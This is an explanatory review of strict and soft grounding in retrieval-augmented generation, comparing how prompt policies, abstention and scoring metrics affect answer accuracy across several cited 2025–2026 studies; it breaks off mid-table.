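# Strict and soft grounding in retrieval-augmented generation: when a model's own knowledge helps or hurts its answers

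## What are strict and soft grounding?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the input of a large language model, which then writes the answer. Developers use it because a language model alone can draw only on its training, which stops at some date and leaves out private files. The model can still use what it learned in training when it has the documents, so developers must decide how far it may rely on each source. Strict grounding requires the model to answer only from the retrieved text and to decline if the text does not support an answer. Soft grounding allows the model to combine the text with what it learned in training. The two policies often differ by a single sentence in the prompt, but the choice can affect which questions get an answer, and a strictly grounded model sometimes scores lower than the same model with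 no documents.

In a RAG pipeline, developers first cut the source documents into short passages, or chunks, and compute an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, a program called the retriever computes its embedding and picks the passages with the nearest embeddings. The system then puts those passages, the question and an instruction into one prompt, and the model generates its answer from that prompt. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) used chunks of 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and retrieved five at a time. Other systems add a keyword search, or a second model that reorders the passages by relevance.

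*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) defines a model's parametric knowledge, or memory for short, as the information stored in its weights. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) defines it by what an experimenter can observe, as the knowledge a model draws on when the prompt supplies no facts. In the notation of *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a model without retrieval assigns a probability P(y | x) to an answer y given a question x, and retrieval changes this to P(y | x, d), where d is a document. If the developer changes only the prompt, the same weights produce both probabilities. A strict prompt therefore does not remove the memory and relies on the model to follow an instruction not to use it.

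### The three conditions as prompts

Researchers also run the model with no documents, a condition called the no-retrieval baseline or closed-book condition, to find out what the documents and the instruction each contribute. Elchafei and colleagues ran all three conditions on GPT-4o mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are small or old models by the standards of late 2026. Their system splits each question into simpler ones, and one of these was about the Sugar Bowl, an American college football game. The table gives shortened versions of the prompts.

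| Condition | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict grounding | Use ONLY the evidence below to answer the question. Reply NO_ANSWER if it does not clearly support one. [Five passages] Which player from Oklahoma participated in the 1951 Sugar Bowl? | NO_ANSWER |
| Soft grounding | You may use the evidence below and your general knowledge. [The same five passages] Which player from Oklahoma participated in the 1951 Sugar Bowl? | Billy Vessels |
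| No retrieval | Which player from Oklahoma participated in the 1951 Sugar Bowl? | Billy Vessels |

Billy Vessels is correct. The retriever had found passages that closely resembled the question, with a similarity of up to 0.82 out of 1. But when an automatic checker looked for a passage that implied the soft answer, the best score was 0.00. Elchafei and colleagues classify this as a case where the model overrode relevant evidence. Their score also fits a simpler reading, that the passages were on topic but not sufficient, meaning they did not hold enough information for a definite answer. If so, the strict model did what its prompt required.

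Other researchers word the two prompts differently. Canedo's strict prompt restricts the model to "only the provided facts", and the permissive one reads "Use the provided information along with your own knowledge to answer the question." The strict prompt also requires a fixed answer format with a list of the facts used, so the two prompts differ in more than the grounding policy.

Some studies use the same labels for different rules. In *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), "Strict" means that the model must put the documents first even when they appear mistaken, and "Soft" means that prior knowledge may override documents that conflict with it. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) compares a STRICT mode, in which the model answers according to the context, with a TRUTH mode, in which it treats the context as possibly misleading and prioritizes the factually correct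 answer. These instructions cover cases where the documents conflict with the model's prior knowledge. The Sugar Bowl prompts mainly cover cases where the documents don't contain the answer, so "strict" scores from different studies may measure different behaviors.

### Truth and faithfulness

An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test that a person can apply. A passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The passage need not contain the sentence itself. In one of the paper's examples, the passage gives the musician George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month his first solo album came out, November 1968. It supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although the reader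 has to work out his age from the dates.

The test does not measure whether a statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues state that judging factuality also requires assessing the quality of the source. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), Monea, Peyrard and colleagues separated grounding from factuality by having a language model write false encyclopedia-style paragraphs, one of which implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Given that paragraph, "Rome" is the grounded answer and "Paris" the factual one.

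Answers can also fail on both counts. Thakur and colleagues asked models about items in the video game Minecraft that the game's wiki documented only after the cut-off date of the document collection. For example, they asked how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The retrieved passages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. The model Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would give 0 points, but it gives 4.

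| | True | False | Policy that permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the text | Harrison was 25 when the album came out | The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome | Strict and soft |
| Not supported by the text | Billy Vessels played for Oklahoma in the 1951 Sugar Bowl | Copper horse armor gives 0 points | Soft only |

Strict grounding permits both cells in the upper row, so a strictly grounded model that receives the invented paragraph should answer "Rome", even though that is false. It forbids both cells in the lower row, which excludes true answers from memory as well as false ones. Soft grounding permits all four cells. Its users accept the risk of unsupported errors to get true answers that the text lacks, and they hope memory will correct some false passages. Abstention (declining to answer) falls outside the table because it makes no claim about the question.

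Faithfulness has no useful meaning when a model is given no text to answer from. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports faithfulness of 0.893 to 0.902 for systems with retrieval and 0.978 for a run with no documents. The scoring tool counted an answer as faithful if it didn't contradict the context, and an empty context contains nothing to contradict.

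In computer science, an answer usually counts as grounded if it adheres to the documents the system supplied, even if they come from the wrong jurisdiction. Lawyers use the word in a more demanding sense. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of commercial legal research tools, scores correctness and groundedness separately and requires that a citation lead to the authority that governs the point. The statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but if the source cited is *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on another subject, the statement is "misgrounded" and counts as a hallucination.

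### Stricter definitions and a scale of strictness

The strict prompt in the Sugar Bowl example forbids adding information but not leaving it out. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2024) add a rule against omissions. They break the text and the answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and mark which facts in the text are essential to the question. An answer is truly grounded if it includes every essential fact and contains only facts that appear in the text.

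Lee and colleagues give the example of an application from a candidate named Gary, who is a student at Seoul National University, has appeared in a magazine and has more than 100,000 Instagram followers. The user asks what relevant experience he has. An answer that omits the magazine contains two of the three essential facts, so its recall is 2/3, and nothing else, so its precision is 2/2. An answer that includes all three facts but adds a YouTube channel, which the application doesn't mention, has a recall of 3/3 and a precision of 3/4. Lee and colleagues' grounding score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is 0.80 for the first answer and 0.86 for the second.

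Precision was generally higher than recall across the 25 models tested, so omissions were the larger problem. Checking only for the correct answer would have missed large differences in grounding. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the expected answer 81.6% of the time and its chat version 84.8%, but their grounding scores were 26.1 and 55.9 because the plain version wrote long answers that mixed in material from memory.

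Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark guards against omission differently. As *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes, models receive a document with instructions such as "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources", which apply even where outside knowledge conflicts with the document. The benchmark disqualifies responses that do not properly address the request before it scores whether the document supports them. One disqualified response is fully supported by the document but tells the user almost nothing. The request was for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the response says only that it is renewable and clean and has "some challenges too".

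Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs*, replace the two-way choice with a scale of three levels:

- In best-effort grounding, the evidence is available to the model, but individual claims need no support.
- In soft grounding, training rewards, self-critique or later revision discourage unsupported claims, which remain possible.
- In hard grounding, the system must support, cite, revise or withhold each claim.

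"Soft" on this scale is stricter than the soft grounding of the Sugar Bowl prompt, which is at the best-effort level because it openly permits general knowledge and discourages nothing. A strict prompt states the rule of hard grounding but has no mechanism to enforce it. Such enforcement is rare. The review by Poudel and colleagues centers on 13 systems that search repeatedly as they reason, and none reached the hard level.

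### How to score answers when a model may decline

A strictly grounded system may abstain from some questions, so one percentage is not enough to describe its results. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, attempts 80 and answers 60 correctly. Its coverage, the share of questions it attempts, is 80/100, or 0.80. Its precision on attempts, the share of attempted questions it answers correctly, is 60/80, or 0.75. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is 60/100, or 0.60, which equals coverage times precision on attempts (0.80 × 0.75).

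Precision and accuracy can rank two models in opposite orders. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on factual questions without documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted 86.7% of the questions and was right on 64.3% of its attempts (its precision), for an accuracy of 55.7% across all questions. The older o3 attempted 98.1% and had a lower precision, 58.2%, but a higher accuracy, 57.0%. Accuracy scores abstentions and errors alike as zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score. A strictly grounded model is instructed not to guess. Whether that is a fault depends on the wrong-answer penalty, which is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one.

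Many studies of question answering report token F1 instead, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap of words between an answer and a reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The full Sugar Bowl question asked which Oklahoma player in the game went on to win the Heisman Trophy, the award for the best college player, and the reference answer was "Billy Vessels". Under soft grounding, the system replied with two correct sentences totaling 23 words, not counting "the", which the usual scoring rules ignore. Two of those words match the reference, so the shares are 2/23 and 2/2, and the token F1 is 0.16. The closed-book answer was just the name and scored 1.00. The strict reply, NO_ANSWER, scored 0. A human reader would have marked the soft and closed-book answers equally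 correct.

### Why people want strictness, and why they want latitude

People who choose strict grounding mostly want answers they can check. A reader can compare a faithful answer with a handful of passages, but an answer from memory comes with nothing to check it against. Strict grounding also suits material that a model could not have learned properly. Lee and colleagues mention private information, terms that only one company uses, and facts that change after training. Another use is answering questions about the text itself, such as what a policy document allows. Jin and colleagues count this among the cases in which users expect the model to follow the context regardless of what it learned elsewhere.

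One argument for letting a model use its own knowledge is that retrievers make mistakes. Thakur and colleagues wrote 700 of their Minecraft questions from passages in the collection, and their retriever placed the right passage among its top five for 91.0% of them. For the other 63 or so, a strictly grounded model has to decline unless another retrieved passage contains the answer, even if the answer is in its weights. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gives an example. The model answered "San Francisco 49ers" when asked, without documents, which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for. When it was given retrieved documents that didn't address the question and told to answer only from them, it replied "Not enough information".

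## How do the two policies score on the same questions?

The Kaepernick question shows how strict grounding can keep a model from giving an answer it learned in training. Measuring how much the choice of policy matters in general requires running both policies on the same questions, which few researchers have done. Elchafei and colleagues ran both on 4,500 questions and added a no-retrieval baseline. Soft grounding scored highest, or tied for highest, with every model on every group of questions. Models usually scored lower with strict grounding than with no documents.

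### The experiment

Of the 4,500 questions, 3,000 came from HotpotQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia in which a question usually takes several facts to answer. The other 1,500 were medical questions based on clinical guidelines and other authoritative texts. Each question went through four steps:

1. A language model split the question into simpler sub-questions, or facets. HotpotQA marks the sentences that a correct answer depends on, and the model turned those sentences into sub-questions. The medical questions have no such markings, so GPT-4o mini worked from the question alone.
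2. The retriever picked five passages for each sub-question.
3. The model under test answered each sub-question three times: with the strict prompt, with the soft prompt and with no passages.
4. The same model merged its sub-answers from each condition into a final answer, which the researchers compared with a reference answer.

All three models used the same sub-questions and retriever. Each cell of the table gives the average token F1 for strict grounding, soft grounding and no retrieval, in that order. The last two rows group the HotpotQA questions by type instead of difficulty.

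| Questions | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, fact retrieval | 0.222 / 0.376 / 0.337 | 0.185 / 0.232 / 0.186 | 0.291 / 0.351 / 0.309 |
| Medical, complex reasoning | 0.176 / 0.357 / 0.340 | 0.089 / 0.161 / 0.127 | 0.226 / 0.306 / 0.306 |
| HotpotQA, easy | 0.550 / 0.624 / 0.564 | 0.519 / 0.613 / 0.498 | 0.196 / 0.315 / 0.230 |
| HotpotQA, medium | 0.528 / 0.687 / 0.582 | 0.501 / 0.699 / 0.504 | 0.196 / 0.351 / 0.182 |
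| HotpotQA, hard | 0.473 / 0.579 / 0.515 | 0.411 / 0.609 / 0.427 | 0.149 / 0.296 / 0.195 |
| HotpotQA, bridge | 0.561 / 0.631 / 0.476 | 0.483 / 0.655 / 0.375 | 0.222 / 0.369 / 0.170 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 0.472 / 0.614 / 0.609 | 0.470 / 0.603 / 0.561 | 0.119 / 0.234 / 0.231 |

Strict grounding scored below no retrieval in all six medical comparisons and in seven of the nine HotpotQA comparisons sorted by difficulty. The largest loss was Gemini's on medical questions that need complex reasoning, where it scored 0.176 with the strict prompt, about half its score with either the soft prompt or no documents. Some other losses are too small to mean much, such as GPT-4o mini's 0.185 against 0.186 on medical fact retrieval and 0.501 against 0.504 on medium HotpotQA questions. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages. The pattern is clearest for Gemini and Llama, while GPT-4o mini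 came close to a tie on most of HotpotQA.

With the soft prompt, which let them use memory as well as the passages, all three models scored higher than they did with no documents at every HotpotQA difficulty level. GPT-4o mini, for example, rose from 0.504 to 0.699 on medium questions. The gains were much smaller on the medical questions, and Llama gained nothing on complex reasoning. The strict and soft prompts came with the same passages, so bad passages alone can't explain the low strict scores. Much of the difference must come from the restriction on memory and the option to decline that came with it.

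### Bridge and comparison questions

Results on HotpotQA differ more clearly by question type than by difficulty. A bridge question requires one fact before the next can be looked up. To answer "What nationality is the director of the film Masked and Anonymous?", one must first find out who directed it. A comparison question names both of its subjects, as in "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Artur Schnitzler?" Strict grounding beat no retrieval for all three models on bridge questions, by 0.05 to 0.11, but lost to it for all three on comparison questions, by 0.09 to 0.14.

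Elchafei and colleagues suggest that models may have the knowledge needed for comparisons well memorized. The question format may also contribute. A comparison often has only two possible answers, so a model with no documents and no option to decline can be right about half the time by guessing. A strict model asked which of two people was born first should decline if it finds only one birth date. If the passages supported 80% of sub-questions, independently of one another, both dates would be available only 64% of the time.

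Bridge questions also require several facts, but the way the researchers split them lets a model skip a step. The film question becomes "Who directed the film Masked and Anonymous?" and "What is Larry Charles's nationality?" The second sub-question names the director, so a strict model that answers it has the whole answer even if it declined the first. The published averages don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so we can't tell how much each of these explanations contributes.

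### A correct memory that documents suppressed

Soft grounding can also make a model miss an answer it knows. One HotpotQA question asks for the national descent of an Ottoman Grand Vizier whose title indicated he had been castrated. The reference answer is "Serb".

| Model | Strict | Soft | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Bosnian | Bosnian | Bosnian |
| GPT-4o mini | NO_ANSWER | Bosnian | Serb |
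| Llama-3-8B | NO_ANSWER | Bosnian | The Grand Vizier |

Without documents, GPT-4o mini answered correctly from memory. With passages and the soft prompt, it wrongly answered "Bosnian", even though the prompt allowed it to use general knowledge. Allowing a model to use its memory therefore doesn't ensure that it will give a correct answer it remembers. Under the strict prompt, the model also failed to give the correct answer, but it declined to answer instead of giving a false one, which would be better for a user who relies on the reply.

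In this example, the documents suppressed correct knowledge only in GPT-4o mini, although Elchafei and colleagues describe it as happening across models. Gemini gave the wrong answer, "Bosnian", from memory too, and Llama's closed-book reply wasn't a nationality, so neither showed correct knowledge to suppress.

The example also shows a problem with the paper's second metric, BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts through embeddings. Gemini gave the same one-word answer under both policies, yet the strict answer scored 0.00 and the soft one 0.13. Llama's average BERTScore under the strict policy is at most 0.131 at every level of difficulty but at least 0.135 for both question types, which can't be right if both sets of averages cover the same questions. These errors matter because BERTScore is less favorable to soft grounding than F1 is. On comparison questions, all three models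 had higher BERTScores with no documents than with the soft prompt. Given the errors, the paper's BERTScores are weak evidence for or against either policy.

### Did the models override the evidence?

Elchafei and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how models use evidence, not how well the retriever finds it. They base this on a classification of every sub-question by its results in the three conditions. The percentages below are their overall figures.

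| Label | Definition | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Retrieval finds nothing relevant, and the strict model declines | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Misalignment | The passages are on topic but contradict the answer or don't support it | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Overridden | The strict model fails, but soft grounding or no retrieval succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Helpful | The model fails without documents, but the strict model succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
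| Robust | All three conditions succeed | 19.0% | 13.6% |

"Overridden" is four times as common as "failure" on the medical questions and seven times as common on HotpotQA. A model can fail under the strict policy and succeed in another condition because it ignored passages that held the answer and relied on its memory, as the name "overridden" implies. It can also do so because the passages were on topic but insufficient, as those for the first Sugar Bowl sub-question may have been.

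The second Sugar Bowl sub-question, "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?", is a clearer case. The strict model declined to answer, and the soft model correctly replied that he won it in 1952. Elchafei and colleagues label this "overridden" because the retrieved evidence was insufficient to support the answer fully, but that label doesn't fit, since the model received no evidence to override.

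Some of the sub-questions with this label probably involve evidence that a model failed to use. When an automatic checker compared the soft answers in this group with the passages, the scores clustered at two extremes, strong support and contradiction. Where the passages strongly supported the soft answer, the strict model had usable text and still failed, which is a reading error or excessive caution, not an override. The label fits well only where the passages contradicted the soft answer.

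The "failure" label evidently depends on how a model responds as well as on what the retriever found. All three models worked with the same sub-questions and the same retriever, so the share of cases in which retrieval found nothing relevant should be the same for each. On the medical questions, the labelled share was 20.6% for Gemini, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama. The low overall rate of 7.0% is therefore poor evidence that retrieval rarely failed.

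The labels are also inconsistent with the final scores. By the definitions in the table, GPT-4o mini succeeded under strict grounding on 65.3% of medical sub-questions ("helpful" plus "robust"). Without documents it could have succeeded on at most 48.5%, the total for the four labels other than "helpful". Yet its final answers scored no better under strict grounding than without documents on fact retrieval, and worse on complex reasoning. A single refusal may have spoiled an answer that needed several facts. Or "success" on a sub-question may have meant something closer to support by the text than to correctness, since the worked example assigns its labels from retrieval similarity and a support score. In either case, the 28.4% and 42.3% show how often a sub-question met the paper's criteria for "overridden" and can't be used to estimate how often models ignored good evidence.

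### Other weaknesses in the comparison

The HotpotQA sub-questions can give away answers. For example, "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?" contains the answer to the original question, and the prompt that merges the sub-answers repeats each sub-question, so a model with no documents could take the name from there. The HotpotQA baseline is not a true closed-book test, because its sub-questions draw on the dataset's supporting sentences. The leak probably favors the two conditions that use memory, since a model that confirms the fact can then repeat the name. It also helps strict grounding somewhat, because a query that names the right person makes the right passage easier to find. It can't explain the medical results, where the sub-questions came from the original question alone and strict grounding still lost in every cell.

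Models can also answer many HotpotQA questions from memory. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-5-mini without documents, with a prompt telling it to give its best guess, and reported correctness of 0.67 on HotpotQA and near zero on LOONG L2, another dataset. Permitting memory can therefore help much more on HotpotQA than on LOONG L2.

F1 lowers strict grounding's scores by giving refusals zero and soft grounding's scores by penalizing long correct answers, as it did with the Sugar Bowl answers. The researchers capped final answers from Gemini and Llama at 15 tokens, which should limit the length penalty when the reference answer is a name. But when the reference is a full sentence, as a medical explanation may well be, the cap would prevent a good answer from matching most of it. This may be one reason no medical score exceeded 0.376.

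The paper also uses a figure of about 30% for two different claims. In the results, Elchafei and colleagues write that about 30% of questions got worse under soft grounding, and they refer to an appendix. In their summary, they write that strict grounding fell below no retrieval in 30% of cases. The appendix plots the difference between soft and strict scores on each medical question, so it bears only on the first claim, and the second has no visible support. Even for the first claim, the appendix text gives no percentage, only "a non-trivial fraction" of questions that got worse. The safe conclusion is that soft grounding scored higher than strict grounding on average but lower on a sizable minority of individual questions.

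### Small changes in strictness

Prompts that all demand grounding can still differ in strictness. Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) tested four versions of such a prompt in *PRISMRAG*, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and questions based on web searches. Every version told the model to ground its answer in the references and allowed it to apologize if they didn't help. The versions differed in the reasoning steps that followed. Prompt A listed three steps. Prompt B merged two of them, reworded another and stressed saying "I don't know" when the information was insufficient. Prompt C was the same as B without that emphasis, and Prompt D only asked the model to think before answering.

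| Prompt | Accurate | Hallucinated | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: original steps | 69.9% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| B: revised steps, stress on "I don't know" | 63.2% | 15.5% | 21.4% |
| C: revised steps, no such stress | 69.2% | 18.7% | 12.1% |
| D: no steps | 69.3% | 19.6% | 11.1% |

"Missing" covers refusals and incomplete answers. From A to B, hallucination fell from 18.4% to 15.5% and accuracy from 69.9% to 63.2%, but those prompts differ in more than one way. B and C differ only in the emphasis on "I don't know". That emphasis raised the missing share by 9.3 points and lowered accurate answers by 6.0 points and hallucinated ones by 3.2. About two-thirds of the answers lost this way would have been right. The share of attempted answers that were accurate rose only from 78.7% to 80.3%, so the model was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to decline.

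Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Kachuee and colleagues subtract the hallucination rate from accuracy, so a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. On that measure Prompt B came last, at 47.7 against 50.5 for C. It would overtake C only if a wrong answer lost about 1.9 times as many points as a right one earned, which is plausible for a medical or legal tool but not for a trivia game.

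### When the text contains the answer

Zhou and colleagues tested strict and soft prompts on the same questions with 15 systems, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave each system a fixed set of passages that included one supporting the correct answer. Under these conditions, soft grounding no longer had an advantage. Average accuracy across the systems differed by less than one percentage point between the two policies on HotpotQA and on two sets of trivia questions, TriviaQA and SearchQA. On medical exam questions, strict grounding led by about one point in English and three in Chinese.

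Both this study and the one by Elchafei and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and HotpotQA. In Elchafei and colleagues' experiment, the model's soft score was well above its strict score at every level of difficulty. In Zhou and colleagues' test, its strict accuracy ranged from 71.1% to 75.4%, depending on where in the passage the answer appeared, and its soft accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. The studies use different metrics and passages, and they split the questions differently. Zhou and colleagues' strict prompt also gives the documents priority without giving the model the option to decline. Their result suggests that prioritizing the documents lowers accuracy only slightly when the documents are right. It doesn't measure how much accuracy would fall under a rule that makes the model decline.

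Individual systems varied more than the averages. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 scored 3.4 points higher under the strict prompt on TriviaQA and 3.4 points lower on SearchQA, with no obvious reason for the reversal. A smaller check, which included margins of error, used 500 TriviaQA questions. Across all 500, Llama-3-8B was 2.4 points less accurate under the strict prompt, a statistically clear loss, while the difference for Qwen3-8B was within the margin of error. On the questions that the models had got wrong without documents, accurate passages led to the right answer 70% to 73% of the time under either policy. When the researchers falsified the supporting passage, systems adopted the false answer more often under the strict prompt.

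Kachuee and colleagues' results also depend heavily on the dataset. When the prompt demanded grounding, Llama 3.1 70B answered 96 of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly and declined none. On 643 questions from CRAG, a benchmark of questions answered from web pages, the same model was right 59.1% of the time with documents and 58.7% without them, a difference of about three questions. Neither result shows the large loss from strict grounding that Elchafei and colleagues found, but Kachuee and colleagues used a less forceful prompt and had a language model judge answers by meaning rather than by word overlap.

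### Retrieval against no retrieval in other studies

Several other studies compare answers with and without retrieval but don't test both policies. Under a strict instruction, the model in *In RAG We Trust?* was about six points more accurate with no context than with the passages its retriever found. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, adding passages from clinical guidelines slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Google's MedGemma 27B for comprehension, reasoning and recall. When the excerpts lacked the answer, the models sometimes declined to respond and sometimes noted the gap and answered from general medical knowledge, so their behavior mixed the two policies.

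The researchers then removed the questions for which a model had flagged the guidelines as lacking the necessary information. On the remaining questions, retrieval improved Llama's scores on complex questions and still lowered them on simple ones. This filter relies on the models to identify missing information, so it may also have removed questions whose answers were in the text but hard to find. Even so, the result is a warning that an average over all questions can hide opposite effects.

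In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), which used questions about scientific papers, frontier models without grounding constraints generally scored better on BERTScore and on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. The researchers' diagnostics traced the advantage to the models' memory, not to the retrieved text. This favors soft grounding for users who want a good answer, but counts against it for those who want to check the answer against the papers. The scores alone don't show whether an answer came from memory or from the retrieved text.

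A system can be fairly strict and still beat its closed-book baseline by a wide margin. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested an assistant for research groups on 199 questions about scientific literature, using three models. With every model, retrieving five passages once before answering scored lower than using no retrieval. Their full system searches repeatedly and reads whole papers, and its reading component must quote a supporting sentence or abstain. It raised accuracy from 0.387 for the model alone to 0.874. Internet access added 0.17 to 0.21 to accuracy, so part of the gain came from outside the local collection. The system still depended on its sources. When the researchers cut off the internet and removed the paper behind a question, it abstained on about nine in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly with the two Qwen models, and on about eight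 in ten with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

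## Why can a strictly grounded model do worse than one with no documents?

Strict grounding scored below the no-retrieval baseline in most of Elchafei and colleagues' comparisons. It can lower scores by making a model give up correct answers it could have given from memory, as happened with the Kaepernick question.

Accuracy falls in this way only when the retrieved text lacks the answer, the model declines, and it would have answered correctly from memory. If it would have answered wrongly, declining doesn't lower accuracy and spares the user a false answer. Documents also supply facts the model never learned. A strict model therefore does worse than the same model without documents only when it loses more correct answers by declining than it gains from the documents.

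### A model that obeyed the instruction completely

The Kaepernick example comes from Iliano Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?*, which tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. The document collection held 19,597 sentences from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and ten passages that Fasolino wrote to cover the facts in the questions. The retriever picked three passages for each question. Fasolino prompted the model to answer only from those passages and to say "Not enough information" if they were insufficient.

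| Condition | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| Strict prompt, three true but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |

Each row covers 147 runs. With retrieved passages, the model attempted 87.8% of the questions and got 88.4% of those right, compared with 83.7% from memory. Its lower overall score with documents was therefore due entirely to refusals. Fasolino found eight questions that the model answered correctly without documents but not with them, and these were the questions for which the retriever had failed to find the relevant passage.

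The off-topic passages simulate retrieval that misses every time. Given these passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. Fasolino concludes that under this instruction the context replaces the model's knowledge instead of competing with it. But the study didn't test the off-topic passages with a soft prompt, so it can't show how many of the refusals would have happened without the strict instruction.

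The six-point gap between the first two rows is much weaker evidence than the total refusal in the third. The gap is nine runs out of 147, and those 147 runs cover only 37 distinct questions. The questions concern famous people and places, which favors answering from memory, and Fasolino warns that questions about facts outside the model's training could give a different result. The closed-book prompt also told the model to use its own knowledge, so the two conditions differed in instructions as well as documents.

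Fasolino also falsified names, numbers or statements in the retrieved passages. The model lost 0.4% of its previously correct answers when no passage was altered, 35.7% when one was, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Many of these losses were refusals, and the model repeated a planted falsehood in at most 23.5% of runs.

### Five abstracts against no documents

Fischer and colleagues found a larger loss on harder material. They used 199 multiple-choice questions about details in biology papers, and all the papers were in the system's collection. In one condition, they put the five best-matching documents into the prompt and asked for a single reply. These documents were abstracts, which tend to leave out the numbers that the questions often asked for.

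| Model | Documents | Coverage | Precision on attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 0.960 | 0.403 | 0.387 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Five | 0.502 | 0.420 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 0.734 | 0.459 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Five | 0.251 | 0.500 | 0.126 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 0.844 | 0.482 | 0.407 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Five | 0.126 | 0.800 | 0.101 |

With five documents, Qwen3.8-27B declined 50% of the questions, up from 4% without any. Its accuracy fell from 0.960 × 0.403 = 0.387 to 0.502 × 0.420 = 0.211. In each product, the first number is coverage, the share of questions it answered, and the second is precision, the share of those answers that were correct. Lower coverage explains the entire loss. With precision unchanged, accuracy would have fallen to 0.202, so the slight rise in precision added about 0.01. The drop of 0.176 is well beyond chance (95% confidence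 interval 0.096 to 0.251).

Without documents, the model attempted 191 questions and got 77 right. With five abstracts, it attempted 100 and got 42 right. On balance, it made 91 fewer attempts, with 35 fewer correct answers and 56 fewer wrong ones. Whether that is worse overall depends on the penalty for wrong answers. But the model was hardly better than chance at declining the questions it would have got wrong, since about 38% of the attempts it gave up would have been right, compared with 42% of those it kept. Because the questions are multiple-choice, some of the 35 lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

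Fischer and colleagues don't mention a ban on using memory in this condition. They attribute the refusals to the Qwen models treating the abstracts as authoritative and declining to answer when a value was missing. If the prompt indeed contained no such ban, the models became strict without being told to, though not consistently. Qwen3.8-27B's precision barely changed from its closed-book level. It should have risen far above that level if the abstracts had supplied the answers to the questions the model attempted, so many of those answers probably still came from memory or guesswork.

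A model can lack the answer even when the retriever finds the right paper. Fischer and colleagues switched to a better embedding model, which raised the share of relevant papers among the top ten results from 0.44 to 0.73, while accuracy rose by only 0.075. An early version of their system also summarized each passage before the answering model saw it, and the summaries left out the numbers that the questions asked for. The model mostly declined to answer rather than giving wrong answers. When the researchers replaced the summarizing step with one that read the full text, accuracy rose from 0.497 to 0.864.

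### Empty replies from gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the largest drop of the three models, from 0.407 to 0.101, but it explicitly declined in only 6% of the 199 turns with five documents. In 162 turns, it stopped without writing a final message. It attempted an answer in the remaining 25 and got 20 right.

Coverage counts neither an empty reply nor a refusal as an attempt. But a refusal implies that the model judged the text insufficient, while an empty reply gives no sign of any judgment. The model also produced 25 empty replies with no documents, so the fault can occur without retrieval, although retrieval made it much more common. Fischer and colleagues used the same prompts for all three models, because adapting them would have hidden what a model trained to use tools loses when it has none. The lack of tools may have caused the empty replies, but the experiment doesn't test this.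 The drop is a warning against adding documents to a prompt without checking how the model responds, but it isn't evidence about strict grounding.

### Irrelevant passages also cause wrong answers

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) first asked each question repeatedly without documents, to separate the questions a model could usually answer from those it couldn't. They then gave it ten passages whose contents they controlled. The irrelevant passages were hard to dismiss because the researchers chose text that resembled the question in meaning and wording. The table covers only the questions Qwen2.5-7B should have been able to answer from memory. The last column is what remains after subtracting refusals and wrong answers.

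| Passages | Declined | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
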